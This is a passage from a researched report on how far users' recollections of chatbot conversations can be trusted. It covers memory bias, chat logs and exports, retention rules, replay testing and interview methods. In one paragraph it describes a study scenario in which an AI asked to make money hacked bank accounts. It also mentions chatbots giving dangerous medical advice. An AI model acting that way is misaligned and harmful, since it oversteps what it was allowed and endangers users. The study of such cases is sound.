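People resist most suggestions. In the robbery experiment, even participants who talked to a chatbot designed to mislead them accepted only a little over a third of the false details. Their confidence averaged about 1.0 for false memories and 2.3 for true ones, on a scale from 0 to 3. Warnings also help. Hope and Gabbert cite an analysis of 25 studies in which warning people that they might have encountered misinformation halved the amount of it they reported, on average.

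Psychologists disagree more about how often suggestion can create a memory of a whole event. In the best-known experiment, researchers suggested to adults that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children. Chan and colleagues report that 25% of participants formed a false memory in the original study and 35% in a larger replication. In an analysis of eight similar studies with 423 participants, 30.4% formed a false memory and another 23% accepted to some degree that the event had happened. The false-memory rate rose to 46.1% when researchers used personal information, asked people to imagine the event and showed them no photograph of it.

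Critics think these figures are too high. The psychologists Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews, in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (2017), concluded that only about 15% of participants in such studies had what qualified as a full memory. Much of the dispute is about how to distinguish remembering an event from picturing it or merely believing it happened. On any of these figures, most participants did not form a full false memory, even though researchers were trying to give them one. The suggested events were also decades old, and an adult has less reason to doubt a story about early childhood than one about last month.

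The main point of an event may be harder to change in memory than its details, as several studies cited in *Self-delivered misinformation* found. However, *The detrimental effects of delay on the endorsement of misleading details* found no significant difference between central and peripheral details, and describes earlier results on emotional events as mixed. Memories of an upsetting conversation may therefore be easier to change than one might expect.

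If a user says "it told me to stop my medication", this evidence gives good reason to believe that the user and the chatbot discussed stopping. A few leading questions are unlikely to make someone remember a conversation that never happened or badly mistake its subject. The words "told me to" are less reliable. The chatbot may have said only that some people stop, and a worried husband or a tick-box could have suggested the stronger wording. Suggestion could also change the user's memory of who first mentioned stopping, whether the chatbot gave a warning, and whether the user had already stopped. These details often determine whether the chatbot gave dangerous advice.

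The earliest version of the story is therefore especially valuable. A text message that the woman sent her sister before she told anyone else could not contain anything she picked up later from a form, a support group or the news. Recalling an event in detail soon afterwards may also protect the memory. Hope and Gabbert describe a study in which armed police officers who wrote detailed accounts before conferring passed none of their errors into one another's final statements. Some other research, however, has found that early recall makes people more suggestible. If the message to her sister already says "it told me to stop", later suggestion can't explain the claim, but she could still have misread the answer.

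## Do blame, shame or a pending claim bias what users recall?

Even without leading questions, users can have reasons to prefer one version of a conversation. Someone who stopped taking their tablets and became ill would probably rather remember following a firm instruction than ignoring a caution. If this preference changes what they remember, it is called motivated recall, which means remembering in a way that favours one's self-image, choices or interests, without intending to deceive. People who do this believe their own account, so testing their sincerity would not reveal the error.

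### Knowing how it turned out

Another bias, hindsight bias, requires no motive. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, found that people who learned an outcome judged it to have been more likely and changed their minds about which facts had been relevant. They were largely unaware of this. In a second experiment, people overestimated how much they would have known without being told.

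Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a public record of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. After one of the failures, in 2025, the researchers concluded that the original experiment had low replicability. The size of the effect in any particular setting is therefore uncertain.

A user harmed by a chatbot's advice may remember it as more reckless than it was, because the danger now seems obvious. They may also wrongly believe they had doubts from the start, which would weaken any complaint they made. This second error may be more common among depressed users. In *Hindsight bias in depression*, people imagined everyday situations that ended well or badly. Those with more depressive symptoms judged the bad endings more foreseeable and remembered having expected worse.

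### Memory for choices

People also tend to remember their choices as better than they were. In *Misremembrance of Options Past* (Mather, Shafir and Johnson, 2000), students chose between two job candidates, blind dates or roommates, each described by a list of good and bad features. One roommate was "good at resolving conflicts" but got very drunk at parties, while the other would lend out a car but left dirty laundry around. Five to 45 minutes later, the students saw the features again, mixed with new ones, and said which person each had described.

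To measure bias, the researchers calculated how far each student's memory favoured option A over option B:

$$(P_A + N_B) - (N_A + P_B)$$

Here $P_A$ is the proportion of positive features the student assigned to A, $N_A$ is the proportion of negative features assigned to A, and $P_B$ and $N_B$ are the same for B. The researchers converted the results to standard deviations from the average and reversed the sign for students who had chosen B. The scores would average zero if choice and memory were unrelated. Their averages ranged from 0.22 to 0.44 across the scenarios, so students remembered the option they had picked somewhat more favourably.

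In some scenarios, students even credited their choice with good features that neither option had. They could not have used these features when choosing, so at least part of the bias must have arisen when they tried to remember.

People may remember their choices favourably more because of inference than self-flattery. A student who can't remember which roommate was considerate might reason that it was probably the one they picked. Henkel and Mather, in *Memory attributions for choices*, told some participants that they had chosen an option they had rejected, and their memories then favoured the option they believed they had chosen. In the same way, a man who followed a website's plan but believes he followed a chatbot's might credit the chatbot with the website's most persuasive points.

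The bias mostly involved good features. Students recognised bad features better than good ones in every scenario, and were generally better at remembering which person the bad features had described. If this holds for advice, users may remember a specific danger, such as "this can poison you", better than the routine warnings that people seem likely to forget. But the students had read the features to make a choice, and a user skimming an answer may pay less attention.

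### Memory for one's own conduct

Users also have to remember their own actions, such as how often they pressed for an answer. The best evidence on this comes from experiments about money. In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 3,190 people, who decided five times how to split a sum with an anonymous stranger. In most of the experiments, participants first said what split they considered fair. After a short break, they had to recall how much they had given on average, and the researchers paid them for accuracy.

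People who had given less than they thought fair tended to remember giving more than they had. People who had met their own standard didn't show this bias, even if they had given little. Those who had given more than they thought fair didn't tend to remember giving less, which suggests that people weren't just filling gaps in memory with what they considered normal.

Many people did not show the effect. Of the 143 people in the third experiment who had given less than they thought fair, 79 remembered the average exactly. Roughly two thirds of the 64 who got it wrong remembered being more generous than they had been.

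Carlson and colleagues then forced a new group to make the same splits as earlier participants and told them they were not responsible for the result. Those who accepted this showed no bias, even when the split violated their own standard of fairness. Some said they still felt responsible, and those who felt responsible for an unfair split remembered it as more generous than it was. The researchers note that these people may have differed in other ways from those who felt no responsibility.

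Some participants may also have known the true figure and given up part of their bonus to look better. The researchers think this unlikely, because the choices were anonymous and participants knew someone could check their answers. A user describing a deleted chat to a friend has less reason to worry about being caught lying.

In a similar game, Saucet and Villeval (2019) found that people remembered their generous choices better than their selfish ones, unless a computer had made the choices at random. But when people misremembered, their errors did not clearly tend to make them look better. Both studies suggest that people protect their self-image only when they feel responsible, but the results differ on how. A user who had demanded an answer five times might remember asking politely, as Carlson's results would suggest, or might just forget some of the demands.

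The bolder claim that people develop "unethical amnesia" for their own wrongdoing has not held up. Maryam Kouchaki and Francesca Gino made it in 2016 on the basis of nine studies. In one, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Memories of Unethical Actions Fade Faster* describes, people who had cheated in a die-throwing game had less clear, vivid and detailed memories of it two days later. However, the vividness of a memory doesn't establish whether it is accurate.

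Stanley, Yang and De Brigard (2018) point out in *No evidence for unethical amnesia for imagined actions* that only one of the nine studies tested accuracy. In that study, 88 people imagined themselves cheating or not cheating in an exam. A week later, those who had imagined cheating got 14.4 of 18 questions about the story right, compared with 15.2 for the others. Stanley and colleagues repeated the test twice and then tried a new story about damaging a parked car, with about 230 people each time, and found no significant difference in any of the three studies. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, also failed to reproduce a result from the original paper, using 584 people instead of 258.

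GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reports that Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after allegations of research misconduct. *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (Byrne, 2025) reports that she denies any misconduct. On the website Many Co-Authors, Kouchaki states that Gino was involved in collecting data for only three of the nine studies, and the accuracy study was not one of them. The main reason to doubt that people forget their misdeeds is therefore that other researchers looked for the effect and didn't find it.

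### Who gets the blame for bad advice

Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019), in *Following wrong suggestions*, asked people to imagine following a suggestion from either a human expert or an intelligent machine that turned out to be wrong. Participants felt significantly less responsible for the wrong choice when the machine had advised it. If feeling responsible drives the bias, and real users react in the same way, they would have less motive to misremember than people who followed a human expert. But the participants only imagined a bad outcome, and people who suffer one may react very differently.

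Working closely with an AI may also change how people divide the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that the usual reasons for expecting people to blame the AI come largely from settings where the person and the AI work separately. A user who developed a plan with a chatbot for weeks might feel that the plan was partly their own, and so blame the chatbot less than someone who asked it one question.

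Onlookers don't consistently blame AI advisers more than human ones. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), people blamed robots more than humans for giving the same advice on a moral question. Average blame ratings were 4.2 for robots and 3.3 for humans when the advice was to act, and 5.3 and 3.4 when it was to do nothing. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), outside judges could give up some of their own money to punish people who had behaved selfishly after receiving advice. The judges held these people more responsible when the selfish advice had come from an AI rather than a human, but did not punish them more.

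People seem more willing to blame an AI that acts on its own. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) described a user who asked an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user and thought it was better able to foresee the harm. When a chatbot only gives advice, the user has to carry it out, so this result is weak evidence of how people assign blame when a user chose to follow advice.

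These experiments measured how people assign blame. They don't show whether people who blame an adviser go on to misremember what it said.

### What users might misremember

Suppose a father keeps asking a chatbot how much medicine to give his daughter until it suggests a dose, and he gives her too much. Carlson's experiments suggest that if he feels guilty, he could remember his questions as milder than they were. He might also remember the answer as firmer, since a firm answer would give him a better excuse, although Carlson and colleagues only tested people's memory of their own actions. Both errors would make the chatbot look worse. They would be less likely if he felt that the chatbot was entirely at fault, because he would have less need to protect his self-image, though anger might distort his memory in other ways.

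Another parent might be too ashamed to mention the chatbot at all, and their fear of criticism would be reasonable. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), people considered several situations in which an AI had behaved badly, and in every situation some of them also blamed the user. Some thought the user had been negligent or stupid, and one said the user had not given the AI clear instructions. People may also give more respectable reasons for using AI than their real ones. Participants in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) said urgency was the main reason they wanted help with an email, but urgency did not predict which emails they preferred help with. The researchers suspect that people partly wanted an acceptable excuse.

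A patient who tells a doctor "I read it somewhere" may be deliberately hiding that the source was a chatbot rather than forgetting it. Either way, the record doesn't mention the chatbot, so anyone who looks only at reports that name one will miss these cases.

Users who are fond of a chatbot may remember it too favourably. People tend to credit the options they chose with good features, and someone who confided in ChatGPT for months instead of their friends has made such a choice. They could make a source misattribution in ChatGPT's favour, such as remembering that it urged them to see a therapist when a friend did. Mather and colleagues tested brief, hypothetical choices, so the effect could be stronger or weaker in a real attachment, and it might reverse if the user came to regret the relationship.

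Guilt can therefore lead users to describe a chatbot as worse than it was, while shame and affection can lead them to leave out what it did wrong. Nobody knows how common these effects are among chatbot users, so there is no basis for applying the same correction to every account.

### Relatives, lawyers, journalists and companies

When a user dies, relatives may have to work out what the chatbot said. A mother who never saw the conversations can remember only what her son told her about them, and her memory of that is as fallible as his would have been. If she finds the chat log, she reads it knowing that he died, so hindsight bias could make an ambiguous line seem like an obvious warning sign. She may also feel guilty for not noticing that he was in trouble, or want to protect his reputation by leaving out some of what he wrote. She may still be right about the chatbot, and may understand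 a private joke or a change in her son's tone that a stranger would miss.

Lawyers for either side want the version of events that helps their client, and journalists may prefer a story with a clear culprit. The company's own staff have an interest in finding that the user ignored good advice. All of them know how the case ended before they read the log.

A company that holds the log can give a misleading account without misremembering anything, by choosing which parts to describe. The user's lawyer can do the same with a copy. In the case of the woman who believed she could reach her dead brother, one side could accurately quote ChatGPT's assurance that she wasn't crazy, and the other could accurately quote its warning that it could never replace him.

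In a dispute, the user is at a disadvantage when only the company still has the record of the conversation. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) suggests that AI systems could help people reconstruct past decisions, including their dates and reasons. In a dispute over a conversation, this would help only if the user received the full record, since a summary written by the company's own system could still be selective.

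### Does a financial claim discredit an account?

A user who sues can gain money from remembering the conversation in a particular way. Suppose she lost $100,000, and her account of how mildly she prompted the chatbot persuades a jury to put her share of the fault at 40% instead of 50%. How much more she recovers, if anything, depends partly on the state's law. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out several rules that American states use when an injured person is partly at fault.

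| Rule | Payment at 50% fault | Payment at 40% fault | Gain to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment falls in proportion to fault | $50,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| Same, but nothing at 50% fault or more | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Nothing if at all at fault | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whatever the user gains, the company loses. It therefore has just as much reason to describe her prompting as forceful.

Users also have reason to worry that a jury will blame them. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American mock jurors to divide the fault in cases of harm involving AI, and 36% gave some of it to the AI system itself. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how the figure is calculated, some of that blame moved to the victim or the AI's user. Nguyen and colleagues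 also cite research by Hans in which jurors were more suspicious of injured individuals, though they held companies to a higher standard of conduct than people. An injured user may therefore face some distrust before anyone questions their memory.

If claimants give more damning accounts than other users, that is weak evidence that the claim biased their memories, because people who remember terrible advice are more likely to sue. Comparing what the same person said before and after deciding to sue would be a better test.

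A user's account can also be biased when no claim is pending. Carlson's participants misremembered their selfish choices even though an accurate answer would have earned them more money. A user who feels guilty could do the same, even with nothing to gain financially.

Even if a claim biases a user's account, the account can keep much of its value as evidence. To take invented numbers, say 60% of users whose chatbot told them to stop their medication would report this, and 10% of users whose chatbot didn't would report it wrongly. A report would then be six times as likely if the chatbot gave the instruction as if it didn't. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the report would raise the probability that the chatbot gave the instruction to 86%. If the prospect of compensation doubled the false reports to 20%, the ratio would fall to three and the probability to 75%. A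 claim would make the report worthless as evidence only if users became equally likely to report the instruction whether or not they had received it.

A claim should also affect memory of some details more than others. A claimant has an obvious stake in who first suggested stopping, how firm the answer was and whether it included a warning, but usually little stake in which evening the chat took place. A claimant who expects the company to produce the log also has a reason to be careful. Details that hurt the person giving them deserve more trust. For example, the man with bromism told his doctors that removing chloride from his diet had been his own experiment, which someone trying to put all the blame on ChatGPT would be unlikely to volunteer.

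## What can chat logs, screenshots and replays settle?

A record made during a conversation avoids the errors that forgetting, suggestion and self-interest later introduce into memory. But it can be incomplete, and some kinds of record are easy to alter. The strongest evidence is usually the company's server log, followed by the user's account export, a shared link, a screenshot and copied text. If no record survives, investigators can only ask the model the same question again.

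### From server logs to copied text

A server log is the company's own copy of the conversation, plus technical data about how the service handled it. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google collects people's prompts and its Gemini chatbot's answers, along with the model's thinking steps, information from connected apps, device identifiers and records of how people interacted with the app. A log this detailed might show when an answer appeared, on which device, and what material the model had used.

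The main weakness of a server log is that the company controls it and may also be the subject of the complaint. The company could hand over only part of the log, or routine deletions could have removed some of it. An outside examiner can look for gaps in the message sequence and compare the log with the user's own export. If the two match, neither side is likely to have altered its copy.

An account export is a copy of a user's data that the company provides on request. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, a ChatGPT export can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link normally expires after 24 hours. The export contains the user's conversations as structured text files, along with a viewer for searching them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied exported histories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the files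 also recorded when each message was created and which model was used. The doctors in the bromism case had to infer the model from the timeline, but an export would probably have named it.

An export can also contain answers that the user no longer sees. Editing a prompt or regenerating an answer in ChatGPT splits the conversation into branches, as Moore and colleagues describe, and the screen shows only one at a time. An examiner has to read every branch, because the user might have regenerated a cautious answer until ChatGPT wrote something more permissive, or might have acted on a dangerous answer and later replaced it.

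Exports are ordinary files, so anyone with a text editor can change a sentence in one. A lawyer can guard against this by watching the user request and download a fresh copy, or by comparing the message identifiers and times in the export with the company's log. The user's computer may also hold traces of the conversation. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) describes how investigators can extract chat logs, cached data and metadata from the app. None of these checks will reveal a conversation that the user deleted long before anyone asked for the export.

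A shared link opens a copy of a conversation on the company's own website, which makes it harder to fake than a file, but the copy may be incomplete. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a link can contain a single answer instead of the whole conversation. On a personal account, the link also leaves out any messages added since the user created or last updated it. A reader could see a dangerous answer without the question that led to it or a correction that followed.

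A shared ChatGPT link stops working if the user deletes the conversation. A recipient with an account can keep a separate copy by continuing the conversation there. Recipients should also check that the link leads to ChatGPT's website. The user's export lists the conversation behind each shared link, so an examiner can find the full version.

A screenshot captures only what was on the screen, which often leaves out the user's question. Screenshots are also easy to fake, because web browsers include tools that let anyone change the words on a page. Even a genuine screenshot can mislead. If a user asked the chatbot to play a reckless doctor in a story and then cropped out the request, the image would look like medical advice. The simplest check is to ask the person to open the conversation, reload the page and scroll up. Reloading replaces any edited text with the version the company has stored.

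Copied text, such as an answer pasted into an email, is the weakest kind of record. It usually doesn't show the time, the model or the question. A user who added notes to it could later mistake their own words for the chatbot's, as people in experiments have confused their own ideas with an AI's. But a sent email has a date, and if the recipient still has it, the user can't have changed that copy. The user can also find the original answer by searching an export of their chats for a distinctive phrase from the email.

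### What genuine records leave out

A transcript of a spoken conversation can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* warns that transcripts are not verbatim and may not match what was said, especially with overlapping speech or background noise. OpenAI keeps the audio for 30 days for two of its three voice options. For the third, it deletes the user's audio as soon as it has transcribed it, unless the user has agreed to share recordings for training. Someone who complains after two months will usually have only the transcript. If it reads "you can take two" and the user remembers hearing "you can't take two", the error could be in the transcript.

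Uploaded files can be missing too. Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* states that exports leave out users' original uploaded files. If Claude misread a photograph of a medicine label, the export would contain its answer but not the photograph, so the user would need their own copy to show the mistake.

An assistant's stored notes about a user can change an answer without appearing in the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot may draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps. ChatGPT sometimes lists these sources below an answer, but the list can be incomplete, and shared links omit it. The stored information also changes over time, so checking it later may not show what ChatGPT used when it gave the advice.

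Saved memories can be useful evidence because they may remain after the user deletes the chats they came from. A note that the user had stopped taking an antidepressant, for example, could help date that decision. Dash and colleagues found that 96% of the 2,050 memories they analysed had been saved without an explicit request, so the user may not know the note exists. They judged that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said.

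These notes mostly describe the user, though, so they may not record the advice. They can also be exaggerated. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found that ChatGPT's memory turned some temporary symptoms into permanent diagnoses. For example, a note that someone has depression might come from a message about one bad week.

Companies also give their chatbots instructions, known as a system prompt, that users don't normally see. An instruction to keep answers short, for example, could lead a chatbot to leave out a warning. Moore and colleagues report that ChatGPT exports include some hidden entries, but users can't confirm that these contain every instruction. Usually only the company can provide the full text that applied on a particular day.

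### Who keeps the records, and for how long

The table summarises the rules for personal accounts on three services in late 2026. They come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's notice and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

| Service | Saved chats | Chats the user deletes | Copies that can last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Kept until the user deletes them | Erased within 30 days | De-identified chats, and chats needed for security or legal reasons |
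| Gemini | Deleted after 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Deleted under Google's general rules | Chats read by human reviewers, for up to 3 years |
| Claude | No fixed limit | Erased within 30 days | Chats flagged as breaking the rules, for up to 2 years; de-identified training data, for up to 5 |

Under its current rules, OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, and its support staff can't restore a deleted chat. Many harms take longer than that to appear. If the man with bromism had deleted his conversation on the first day of his three-month experiment, these rules would normally have erased it about two months before any doctor asked about it.

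People have even less time to recover temporary chats. OpenAI says ChatGPT users can't reopen a temporary chat from their history once they leave it without saving, although the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours.

The copies of chats that companies keep longest may be the hardest to use. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, and Anthropic de-identifies the chats it keeps for training, so neither company could easily find one person's conversation among them. Feedback may be more useful because Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years. A user who clicked thumbs-down under a bad answer may have unintentionally preserved a record.

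Some users have to ask someone else for their records. ChatGPT's Business and Enterprise accounts have no self-service export, so employees must ask whoever manages the company's account. Other businesses build their own chatbots on models such as Claude and send messages through Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic normally deletes these messages within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* After that, the business running the chatbot may have the only copy.

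Chat records can also pass to a new company. In December 2026, the bankrupt company Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its platform. According to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will receive user information so that people can keep using their accounts and reading their old chats, but it will not receive under-18s' accounts or the associated data. The sale needs approval from a bankruptcy court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

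Excluding children's data from the sale protects their privacy but could make some claims harder to investigate. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that Character.AI faces lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm. The buyer won't have the under-18s' chats that could support or contradict such claims, and Character.AI's announcement doesn't say who will keep them or for how long. Families who need these chats would be wise to ask for them to be preserved before the sale closes, which the company expects around 31 December.

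### The privacy cost of keeping and sharing logs

The Character.AI sale also shows a drawback of keeping records, since the transfer preserves adults' chats but gives them to a company those users never chose. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal depended on a court order allowing the chats to move without users' further consent. People may object strongly when companies keep more than they promised. After ChatGPT users learned that a court order had led OpenAI to preserve deleted chats, one angry post drew more than a million views, according to VentureBeat.

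Sharing a chat log can reveal far more than is needed to settle a dispute. Zaman and Hoque analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found personal health data in 21.31% of the conversations and rated the privacy risk as high to extreme in 3.62%. The median participant had 75 conversations, about 16 of which would contain health data at the average rate. Someone who shares a full export to prove what one answer said could therefore expose many unrelated medical details.

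Sharing only one conversation avoids this problem but lets the user choose what others see. In a serious dispute, a neutral examiner could search the full export and disclose only the relevant conversations, including any that contradict the user's account. A doctor can often read the conversation on the patient's phone, which creates no extra copy.

### Replaying the question

If the record is gone, investigators can try a replay, as the doctors did in the bromism case. They can learn little from a single answer because answers vary. A more informative replay has five steps.

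1. Recover the model version and whatever else could have shaped the answer, including earlier messages, saved memories, hidden instructions and web search results.
2. Decide in advance what will count as a match. "Recommends bromide in food" is a much stricter test than "mentions bromide".
3. Write many versions of the question, since the user may not remember the exact wording.
4. Ask each version many times, starting a new conversation each time so that one answer can't influence the next.
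5. Report how often the answer matched for each version, including the versions that never produced a match.

Suppose none of 300 independent runs produces the reported answer. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

Investigators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For other numbers of runs, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs.

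A dangerous answer can harm many people even if the assistant gives it less than 1% of the time. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 74% chance of seeing no match in 300 runs ($0.999^{300} \approx 0.74$), and investigators would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But if a million people each asked such a question once, about 1,000 of them would get the answer. So a failed replay doesn't refute a report, especially since users who received the dangerous answer have more reason to complain than those who received a safe one.

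The calculation also applies only to the questions investigators ask, so trying many phrasings of a question can reveal more than repeating one. Suppose one in 20 natural phrasings always produces the dangerous answer, and the others never do. An investigator who picks one phrasing at random and runs it 300 times has a 95% chance of never seeing that answer, although 5% of users would get it. Running 60 different phrasings once each would give a 95% chance of finding it ($1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$).

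A replay that reproduces the reported answer shows only that the model could have given it. How much this supports the user's report depends on how often the answer appears and how hard investigators had to try to get it. The report is easy to believe if an ordinary question produces the answer in 60% of runs, but the replay adds much less support if the answer appears once in 3,000 runs, and only after a leading question. Someone who tries hundreds of phrasings and publishes only the one that worked can make a rare failure look common.

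A replay is weaker evidence when the original model has been retired, whether or not it reproduces the reported answer. Companies may correct an error that attracts publicity, so a newer model may answer safely where the old one didn't. Illingworth's replay of the bromism patient's question has this weakness. A newer model could also make an error that its predecessor never made. Even a model still available under the same name may have new instructions or safeguards.

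Missing conversation history causes similar problems, since even notes from an unrelated chat can change an answer. A user who had argued with a chatbot for an hour, or had asked it to drop its usual cautions, could get an answer that the final question alone would almost never produce. Investigators can invent a plausible history, but then the result depends on their guess as well as on the model.

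### What a complete log cannot show

Even a complete log, with every branch and hidden instruction, can't show how the user understood an answer. The user's next message sometimes helps. If a woman replies "OK, I'll stop tonight", she evidently took the answer as permission, whatever the chatbot wrote. But if she closes the app without replying, the log may not show whether she read to the end. If she shares the account with her husband, it may not show which of them was reading.

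The log also leaves out other influences. She may have read a forum that evening or talked to a friend who had stopped taking the same drug. Her browser history and text messages could reveal some of this, though looking through them would intrude further on her privacy.

Other dated records can help establish whether the answer caused her to act. If pharmacy records show that she had stopped collecting her tablets a month before the chat, the chatbot probably didn't give her the idea, although it may have encouraged her to stay off them. If she stopped the morning after the chat, it is more plausible that the chatbot influenced her. But she might have already decided to stop and asked only for reassurance, which the log may not show.

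## How should a single report be taken and weighed?

A chat log can't show what a user understood, and many users no longer have one. Someone has to ask the user, and the way they ask affects both how much the user recalls and how much of it is right. Psychologists have studied how to question crime witnesses for decades. They designed their methods mostly for things people saw, so a doctor or lawyer would need to make some changes to use them for chatbot advice.

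### Two tested interview methods

Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the cognitive interview for questioning cooperative witnesses. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the surroundings again and remember how they felt (context reinstatement). The interviewer also asks them to report everything, however trivial. In the original version, witnesses then recalled the events in a different order and from someone else's point of view. The first two steps are the most widely used and most effective, according to *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview©* (Horry, Hughes and colleagues, 2020).

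The Self-Administered Interview puts those two steps into a booklet that witnesses complete on their own. Gabbert and colleagues introduced it in 2009 for incidents with more witnesses than the police can interview quickly. The witness writes a free account, adds anything else they remember about the people involved, sketches the scene and answers prompts about things they may have left out, such as the weather or how well they could see.

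The table shows each method's average effect in meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. "SD" stands for standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers compare experiments that counted details differently.

| Comparison | Correct details | Incorrect details | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive interview against an ordinary interview | 0.87 SD more | 0.28 SD more | 85% against 82% |
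| Self-Administered Interview against other first accounts | 0.99 SD more (about 23 details) | 0.75 SD more (about 3 details) | 2 points lower |
| Later accounts, with and without an earlier Self-Administered Interview | 0.56 SD more (about 11 details) | No reliable difference | 3 points higher |

The figures for the cognitive interview come from an early analysis of 42 studies. *The Cognitive Interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010) reviewed 25 years of research and again found a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors.

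The booklet produced about seven extra correct details for each extra error, so roughly 87% of the additional material was right, a little below the accuracy of the ordinary accounts in most of the studies. Horry and colleagues suggest that witnesses lower their threshold for reporting a detail when someone asks them for everything. For a chatbot report, the extra details are usually worth the extra errors if the user also marks what they are unsure of.

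Much of the booklet's advantage may come from having some structure. It did far better than free recall, but in the three comparisons with another structured method, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. A complaints office could therefore probably write its own form without losing much. Two of the five researchers on the meta-analysis helped to develop the booklet, though they give it away.

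The evidence that the booklet protects later memory is less settled. *The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising the misinformation effect* (Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson) found that the booklet improved immediate recall but didn't lead to more correct information one to two weeks later. Some earlier studies also found a smaller benefit when witnesses had paid only partial attention to the event or completed the booklet a day or more later. Both conditions are common among people who complain about a chatbot.

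A bigger problem is that neither method has much improved people's recall of conversations. *Study of mnesic instruction aiming at improving conversation recall*, a thesis from the University of Lille, cites one study in which the cognitive interview did not improve recall of what was said, and three in which it improved it only slightly. Picturing a room may help a witness remember a robber's jacket more than a sentence someone spoke. An interviewer who uses these methods to ask about chatbot advice should expect the user to remember more about the circumstances but only a little more of what the chatbot wrote.

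### Taking a report about a chatbot

The methods can still improve on a tick-box form or a casual chat, mainly because the user does most of the talking. No one appears to have tested a version for reports of what a chatbot said. The following procedure adapts what has worked with witnesses.

1. *Secure the log without showing it to the user.* Ask the user to request an export and save the file unopened, and not to delete or continue the chat in the meantime. The wait for the export leaves time for the interview. If the user has already reread the conversation, write down when. The interviewer should avoid reading it too, for the same reason that an officer running an identity parade shouldn't know which person is the suspect.
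2. *Take a free account.* Ask the user to think back to where they were, what device they were using and what was worrying them. Then ask for everything they remember, including the parts they are unsure of, and don't interrupt. The University of Birmingham's *Do you think that Eyewitness Testimony is Reliable?* gives "Tell me what happened?" as an example of a suitable opening.
3. *Ask open questions about what the user has mentioned.* If they bring up a dose, ask what the answer said about the dose. Don't introduce anything from news stories or from other users' complaints.
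4. *Ask separately about wording, warnings, prompts and other sources.* Find out whether the user is giving the chatbot's exact words or its meaning, and what, if anything, it wrote about risks. Ask what they had typed before the answer and whether they had asked the same thing earlier. Then ask where else they had read or heard about the subject, before or since, and whom they have told. Record how sure they are of each answer.
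5. *Go through the log together and keep both versions.* Mark each difference and ask the user about it, but leave the original account as it was. A user may explain that they never scrolled down to the warning, which neither the log nor the first account would reveal.

The interviewer should record the whole session, because notes tend to omit the questions. Lamb and colleagues (2000) compared recordings of interviews about suspected child abuse with "verbatim" notes by experienced investigators. The notes left out 25% of the relevant details the children gave and 57% of what the investigators said. If the question is missing, someone who reads "it told me to stop" can't tell whether the user volunteered the phrase or agreed to it when the interviewer suggested it.

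The same care applies to written forms. Compare two versions of one question:

- *Leading:* "Did the chatbot tell you to stop your medication without warning you about the risks? Yes / No"
- *Better:* "What did the chatbot write about your medication? Include anything you are unsure of, and say if you don't remember."

The first version already states the instruction and the missing warning, the two facts it is meant to check. It also combines them, so a user who read a firm instruction followed by a warning has no correct box to tick. Users who have forgotten what the assistant said have to guess. Answers to the better version take longer to read and code, but an office can add tick-boxes on a later page, once the user has finished writing.

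### Recalling before rereading

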